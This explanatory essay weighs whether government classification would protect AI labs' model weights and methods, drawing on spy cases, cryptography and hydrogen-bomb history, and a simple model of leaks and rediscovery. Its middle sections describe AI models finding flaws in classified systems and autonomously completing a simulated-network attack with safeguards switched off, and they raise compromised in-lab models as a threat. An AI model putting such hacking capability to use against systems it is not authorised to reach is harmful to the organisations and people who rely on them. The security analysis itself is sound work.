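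The same could easily happen to an AI lab that had classified its best training methods. Engineers would still use ordinary computers for unclassified work, and a patient thief could piece together a good deal about the methods from the budgets, bug reports and purchase orders stored on them.

Even intelligence agencies have unclassified systems. Hackers breached one at the CIA in November 2026, according to a source quoted in the Associated Press's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026).

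#### Files taken home

Classified files can also end up on an ordinary computer. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, took Top Secret material home for years, apparently to get more work done. Press reports said Russian hackers had obtained some of it from his computer through antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, which denied helping them. Pho pleaded guilty to willful retention of national defense information and received a 66-month prison sentence in 2018.

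Pho's case shows how a penalty aimed at insiders can help against hackers. An AI engineer who takes a confidential file home to finish work has probably not committed trade-secret theft, because the engineer does not mean to benefit anyone else or injure the company. If the file were classified, the engineer could go to prison. That threat gives staff a reason to keep secrets on the isolated network, though it did not stop Pho.

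#### How far to trust this record

Hackers are known to have taken far more from connected systems than from isolated ones, which suggests that isolation works well, but the known thefts are a poor sample. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public. A government that discovers a theft from its Top Secret network has strong reasons to keep it secret, and some thefts may never be discovered. Isolation probably makes hacking much harder and rarer, but the most capable states may still succeed.

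### Hacking by AI models

#### Senator Warner's statement

In 2026, AI models themselves raised new doubts about the security of classified networks. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Anthropic's Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source.

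An unnamed official gave a more cautious account in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). Anthropic and American intelligence agencies tested the systems together, and Mythos found weaknesses within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the episode as a test rather than a break-in from outside.

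The official's version is much less alarming than Warner's, because finding a weakness in a system is not the same as using it to break in. It is also more specific, but neither man published any evidence, and the public does not know how many systems were involved or what access the testers gave the model. If the testers started the model inside an isolated network, a foreign intelligence service would have had to get into that network before it could use the same weaknesses.

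More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that month to oppose its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They were not responding to Warner. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their view is only partly reassuring, because if other models are nearly as capable, other countries may soon be able to run the same tests on American systems.

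#### The December 2026 cyber-range results

The best public evidence of how well models can hack comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks built for testing attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range in which the UK's AI Security Institute simulated a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest range, a better-defended network called Zero Energy that had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both newer models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help.

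In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions were favorable because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

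Zero Energy imitated a company's network, so the result applies more to the ordinary systems of AI labs than to classified ones. It means an attack that once needed a skilled team may soon cost less than a restaurant meal. Nevo had already warned that AI would make less wealthy attackers more dangerous. RAND based its 2024 security levels on attackers' resources, and a lab secured against criminal gangs may now face gangs with abilities that only states used to have.

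AI makes hacking cheaper, which makes isolating a network more valuable. A model running in a foreign data center cannot direct an attack step by step on a network it has no connection to. A foreign intelligence service could still use the model in advance to find flaws in software that the isolated network runs, and then write a program that works on its own once inside. But an AI lab's isolated network also contains powerful models and the chips to run them, so an intruder who gained control of one of those models would not need to bring any AI along. Thiergart and colleagues include compromised models among the threats their standard should address, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for that threat.

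### The same rules without classification

Thiergart and colleagues based their building requirements on the government's standards for secure rooms, replacing "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information". The lab's chief security officer would approve the building instead of a government official. The engineering does not require the information to be classified.

The harder problem is to make every lab follow the rules. The government could do it in several ways.

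Pentagon contracts already set more than 100 security requirements for companies that hold sensitive unclassified data. For years the Pentagon mostly let these companies assess themselves, and the Navy contractor lost its missile plans in 2018, just after the deadline for complying. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in outside assessments for some contracts. Mitch and colleagues point out that such rules bind only companies that want government business, and that a lab might give up the contract if the rules were too strict.

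Congress could require companies to get a license to train or hold the most capable AI models, with security rules like those for nuclear power plants. Companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a nuclear plant, and the commission's rules protect "Safeguards Information", such as details of a plant's guards and alarms. Although this information is not classified, companies must keep it on computers that no unauthorized person can reach through a network, and federal law allows criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

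Mitch and colleagues describe a security law that would require developers of high-risk models to register them, submit security plans and accept inspections. Government hackers would test the developers' defenses, and a regulator could impose penalties or suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues think that, of the approaches they compare, this one would give the best protection against foreign states and impose the heaviest costs on industry.

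Any of these could require an isolated network, and all could be limited to model weights and a few sensitive projects. Classification has the advantage that the government already has the standards, inspectors and approved encryption equipment, whereas a new regulator might need years to hire people who understand both espionage and AI. Cleared staff can also read secret reports about how foreign hackers are attacking labs, but agencies can clear selected employees to read them without classifying the company's own research.

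Neither a law nor a classification order can immediately provide the necessary equipment. Like secure buildings, chips with the necessary protections take years to develop, according to Thiergart and colleagues. If the government classified a lab's weights tomorrow, the lab might have to stop using them until it had an approved place to keep them.

### Models that customers use

A model that serves millions of customers cannot stay on an isolated network, because every question and answer has to cross an outside connection. It also needs copies of the weights in many data centers, and each copy gives a thief another target. RAND therefore applies level 5's complete isolation to weights "except for production use".

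Confidential computing can reduce the danger by keeping the weights encrypted except inside the chip that uses them, so someone who breaks into the rest of the computer cannot read them. RAND's experts strongly supported it in 2024 but said it was not ready for everyday use. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial products do not claim to withstand physical attacks. RAND also recommended developing devices that would hold the weights and do nothing except accept questions and return answers.

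Even a perfect device of this kind would leave the model's answers exposed, and a rival can use them to train its own model.

If the government classified the weights of a commercial model, it would have to take the model off the market or make an exception that left copies in data centers connected to the internet. It could more easily classify a lab's unpublished research and the models the lab keeps for itself. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind such a lab, whose models do most of its AI research and are more valuable to it for research than as products. That lab could cut its best models off from the internet without losing many customers, but its researchers would have to work inside the isolated network too.

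## Does classification stop others from discovering the same thing?

A rival may work out an AI lab's secret through its own research, without stealing it. Classification's criminal penalties for disclosure don't apply in that case, because nobody has passed the secret on.

### A duty needs someone to owe it

Classification does not bind a researcher in Hangzhou who independently has the same idea as an American lab, because a duty of secrecy comes from signing an agreement or receiving a marked document. Trade-secret law also permits independent discovery, so classification gives the lab no extra protection against it. A patent would help more, because its owner can stop others from using the invention even if they came up with it themselves. But the patent office publishes the patents it grants, and a foreign government could read the patent and ignore it.

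American law can sometimes bar independent discoverers from disclosing what they find, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons data. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret even if the government had no part in it, and violating the order is punishable by up to two years in prison. That law relies on inventors bringing their ideas to the government, so an AI lab that never seeks a patent on a training method would never receive a secrecy order, and neither law does much to restrain a laboratory in China.

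Model weights are safer from rediscovery than ideas are. Two teams working on the same problem may well find the same idea, but they won't produce the same weights by chance, because training starts from random numbers and small differences in the data or settings change the result. A rival that wants those exact weights has to copy them, or else pay to train an equivalent model.

Criminal penalties for disclosure protect a model's weights better than they protect the lab's lead. A lab values its weights for what the model can do, and a rival's model may do the same things with quite different weights. Once an equally good model is free to download, a spy has much less reason to steal the original.

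### Britain's secret codes

The history of cryptography shows that even perfect secrecy can do little to prevent rediscovery. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, often by courier. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed in a secret report that they might not need to. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson each found a practical method, Cocks in 1973 and Williamson in 1974.

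Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California, knew nothing of this when they published a method equivalent to Williamson's in 1976. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, described one equivalent to Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

No leak from GCHQ ever came to light. The agency kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but its lead over the public lasted only four, and its lead on Williamson's method lasted two. Harsher penalties for disclosure could not have extended either lead. Britain also gained little commercially from being first, because secrecy kept its companies from building products on the idea.

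In 1977 an NSA employee tried to slow the outsiders down by writing to the professional body for electrical engineers, warning that publishing work on cryptography might break arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Hellman still presented his group's results at a conference that autumn.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union needed about three years to match the American hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952, using a design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out the year before. Soviet scientists tested a bomb based on the same principle in November 1955.

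Spying helped the Soviet nuclear program, but it probably doesn't explain how Soviet physicists arrived at the Teller-Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow. Fuchs had also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but British police arrested him in 1950, before Teller and Ulam found the design that worked. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues tested a weaker type of bomb in 1953 and came to the same principle as Teller and Ulam in 1954.

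Historians still argue over how many hints the Soviets had about the hydrogen bomb. Fallout from the 1952 American test might have revealed something about the design, but by Sakharov's account a chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. The test did show the world that a hydrogen bomb was possible. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968, so the delay ranged from three years for the Soviet Union to almost sixteen for France, even though the physics was the same for everyone.

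In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tried to measure how hard it would be to rediscover the atomic bomb. In its Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next, two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience tried to design one from public sources. A third with the same background later replaced one of them. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment, and the laboratory's weapons scientists told them what the result would have been.

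By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a credible design for a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two basic types. They had advantages over the scientists of the 1940s, including two decades of published physics and the knowledge that a bomb could work. They also didn't have to produce any plutonium, which would have been much harder for a real country than designing the bomb.

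### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the government tried to use the "born secret" rule against Howard Morland, a journalist who had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and had put the explanation together from published material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees.

The government sued to stop publication. Zhang and Henderson recount its argument that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, even if each was public. Judge Robert Warren barred the article that March. The law required "reason to believe" that the information would be used to injure the United States, and the judge seems to have assumed this requirement was met once he thought the article could do harm.

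The order held for about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter that a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed in September. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No appeals court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

The lawsuit may have made rediscovery easier, because it drew attention to the subject and suggested that Morland was broadly right. A similar law for AI would have the same problem, because independent researchers could obey it only if they could recognize a forbidden training method when they discovered it. The government would therefore need to describe the method in some detail, and foreign labs could read the description too.

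### Secrecy orders on wartime inventions

*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, studies the effects of the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on about 11,200 patent applications during the Second World War. The orders were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order halted work on the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war.

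Gross compared inventions and technical fields affected by the orders with unaffected ones. He found that inventors moved away from the affected fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made the inventions harder to sell and harder for others to build on. But they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

This study provides some of the best evidence that secrecy slows down people who don't know the secret. It is weaker evidence about foreign rivals, because it measured American invention and cannot show whether German or Japanese engineers made the same discoveries. Officials also chose which applications to restrict, so the secret inventions may have differed from the others to begin with.

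### How much time do penalties buy?

A simple model shows how rediscovery limits the value of preventing leaks. Suppose a lab has a secret that a rival can get in only two ways, through a leak or through its own research. Each has a constant chance of happening at any moment, and the two are independent. The lab's average lead is then:

Expected lead = 1 ÷ (leak rate + rediscovery rate)

Assume that such a secret leaks at a rate of 0.4 a year, or once every two and a half years on average, and that criminal penalties cut the rate in half, to 0.2. That is a generous assumption, since penalties do least to stop the spoken leaks through which ideas most easily escape. If rivals would need four months on average to find the idea themselves, the rediscovery rate is three a year:

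1 ÷ (0.4 + 3) = 0.294 years, or 107 days

1 ÷ (0.2 + 3) = 0.313 years, or 114 days

Penalties that halve the leaks add about a week. If rivals would need three years to rediscover the result, the rediscovery rate is only one-third per year, and the same penalties add about six months. The table shows these cases and two others. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the model behaves.

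| Average time for rivals to rediscover the secret | Lead at 0.4 leaks a year | Lead at 0.2 leaks a year | Gain | Lead with no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.5 months | 3.8 months | 1 week | 4 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 months | 10 months | 6 weeks | 1 year |
| 3 years | 16 months | 22.5 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| Never | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | No limit |

The last row describes a particular file of weights. Nobody else will produce the same weights independently, so halving the rate of theft doubles the time before a rival gets them. The file would still lose its advantage when somebody trained an equally good model.

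The first row shows that when rivals will soon find an idea themselves, even a law that prevented every leak would add only two weeks of protection. The security measures that come with classification could easily delay a lab's own research by more than that. *Situational Awareness* uses a 10% slowdown as an example of what strict security might do to a lab's research. At that speed, a lab would need about two extra weeks to make a discovery that would otherwise take four months.

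The number of rivals matters too. In this model, if three labs work separately and each would need three years on average, the first will succeed after about one year, and halving the leaks adds six weeks instead of six months.

The model simplifies how leaks and discoveries happen. A rumor that a method works can speed up a rival's research without revealing the method, and the chance of rediscovery probably rises over time as public knowledge improves. In the model, a leak also ends the lead, but in practice a rival still has to put the idea to use.

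### Open models are months behind

Nobody has measured how long rivals take to rediscover a secret AI technique. The nearest substitute is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined set of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

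Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two earlier open models were four to seven months behind and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

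In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. To delay the spread of these abilities, it offered the model only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a 2026 Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, acknowledges that by September GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and anyone could download it. The head start did let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

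Using these lags directly as rediscovery times in the model would be a mistake. When a Chinese model matches an American one, its developers may have discovered the same technique, found a different one, or worked it out from public papers. They may also have hired someone who knew it, stolen it, or trained on the American model's answers. The test scores are the same in every case. Stopping theft could lengthen the lead a great deal if stolen secrets explain most of a four-month lag, but it would hardly help if rediscovery explains most of it.

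The lags also leave out the time before a model's release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that companies keep leading models in-house for months before releasing them, and that OpenAI had one with gold-medal mathematical ability that it did not plan to release for months. If a lab uses a model privately for four months and rivals match it three months after release, the lab was seven months ahead, unless the rivals also had better unreleased models.

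In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading labs, which had stopped publishing their methods, would pull years ahead of their rivals unless their secrets leaked. In 2026 the public gap is still measured in months. This gap alone does not prove him wrong, because the secrets may have leaked.

### Ideas that outsiders can see

Once a company releases a product, its rivals know what is possible and can focus on reproducing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

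Some secrets are easier to discover from outside than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its test results, its answers and how quickly it responds. For example, anyone who used a model that reasons before answering could see the general idea. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign, so a law against leaks would protect it for longer.

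### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without discovering or stealing the methods that produced them. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI estimates that this may let a lab reach similar results with several times less computing power, although the evidence is patchy.

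Distillation doesn't take much data. Researchers distilled the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models using around four billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of distilling Claude. If the accusation against Moonshot is right, copying may partly explain Kimi's short lag.

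Distilled models usually fall short of the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Training on another model's answers also does not replace all the trial and error a model needs to reason well across many kinds of task.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said the resulting copies did not fully match the originals but sold for less. He promised to warn American companies, to help them coordinate their defenses and to look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

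Classifying a model's weights or training methods would not prevent distillation, because the distiller collects answers that the company sells to the public. Taking the model off the market would stop it, and a company can do that without the government. Blocking suspicious customers is less drastic, but someone who spreads the questions over thousands of accounts may be hard to spot.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

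A dispute in mathematics shows how hard it can be to tell rediscovery from a leak. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 of its AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen it and said that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which requires no outside force.

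Either account could be true. Strong teams often reach the same result at about the same time, and a few words about which method looks promising can save a rival months of searching. The public evidence does not show which happened here.

If the method had been classified, a prosecutor would have faced the same uncertainty. They would have had to prove that a particular person disclosed the method, and the defense could have argued that OpenAI's agents found it themselves. When rediscovery is quick, a real leaker is more likely to escape punishment, which lowers the expected penalty.

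The 88 hours are worrying for a lab that relies on secrecy. A rival that once needed a team of specialists working for years may soon need only a hint and enough chips to run thousands of agents. The same agents also help the leading lab make its next discovery, and the lab with the most chips can run the most agents.

### Why secrecy can still buy time

Rivals who know an idea may still lack the computing power to use it. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.3, combined.

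Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a lab that understood a new technique on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. Rich labs can also copy what poorer ones publish.

Rediscovery also depends on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments and much less on final training runs. Many of those experiments fail. A rival can see from a finished product that something worked, but it cannot see which approaches the lab tried and abandoned, so it may have to pay to try them again. An engineer who remembers those failures could save a new employer a lot of money, so a penalty for disclosure might do more to protect failed experiments than to protect the successful idea.

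Practical skill is also hard to rediscover. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that published papers were not enough, and that the only laboratories to succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. AI researchers likewise learn from experience how to tell when a training run is going wrong and what to change. Much of this skill may never be written down, even in classified documents.

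Nuclear physics offers an early example of secrecy delaying a rival. In 1940 American scientists found that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor, and they agreed not to publish the result. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher quote a history of classification that suggests the German program might have gone differently had its scientists seen the American result. Some historians think cost also turned the Germans away from graphite. The American physicists kept the secret voluntarily, before the government had a formal system for classifying atomic research.

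Aschenbrenner also cites trading firms, which keep their secrets for years even though people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could give away everything that made a firm profitable. He thinks AI labs could do the same, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the important details of any one breakthrough. He also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not.

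Classification would be most useful for secrets that leave no trace in a product and take rivals years to find. Officials would have to identify these in advance, and they could easily guess wrong. When Clifford Cocks found his encryption method at GCHQ in 1973, nobody there could have known that three researchers in Massachusetts would publish it four years later.
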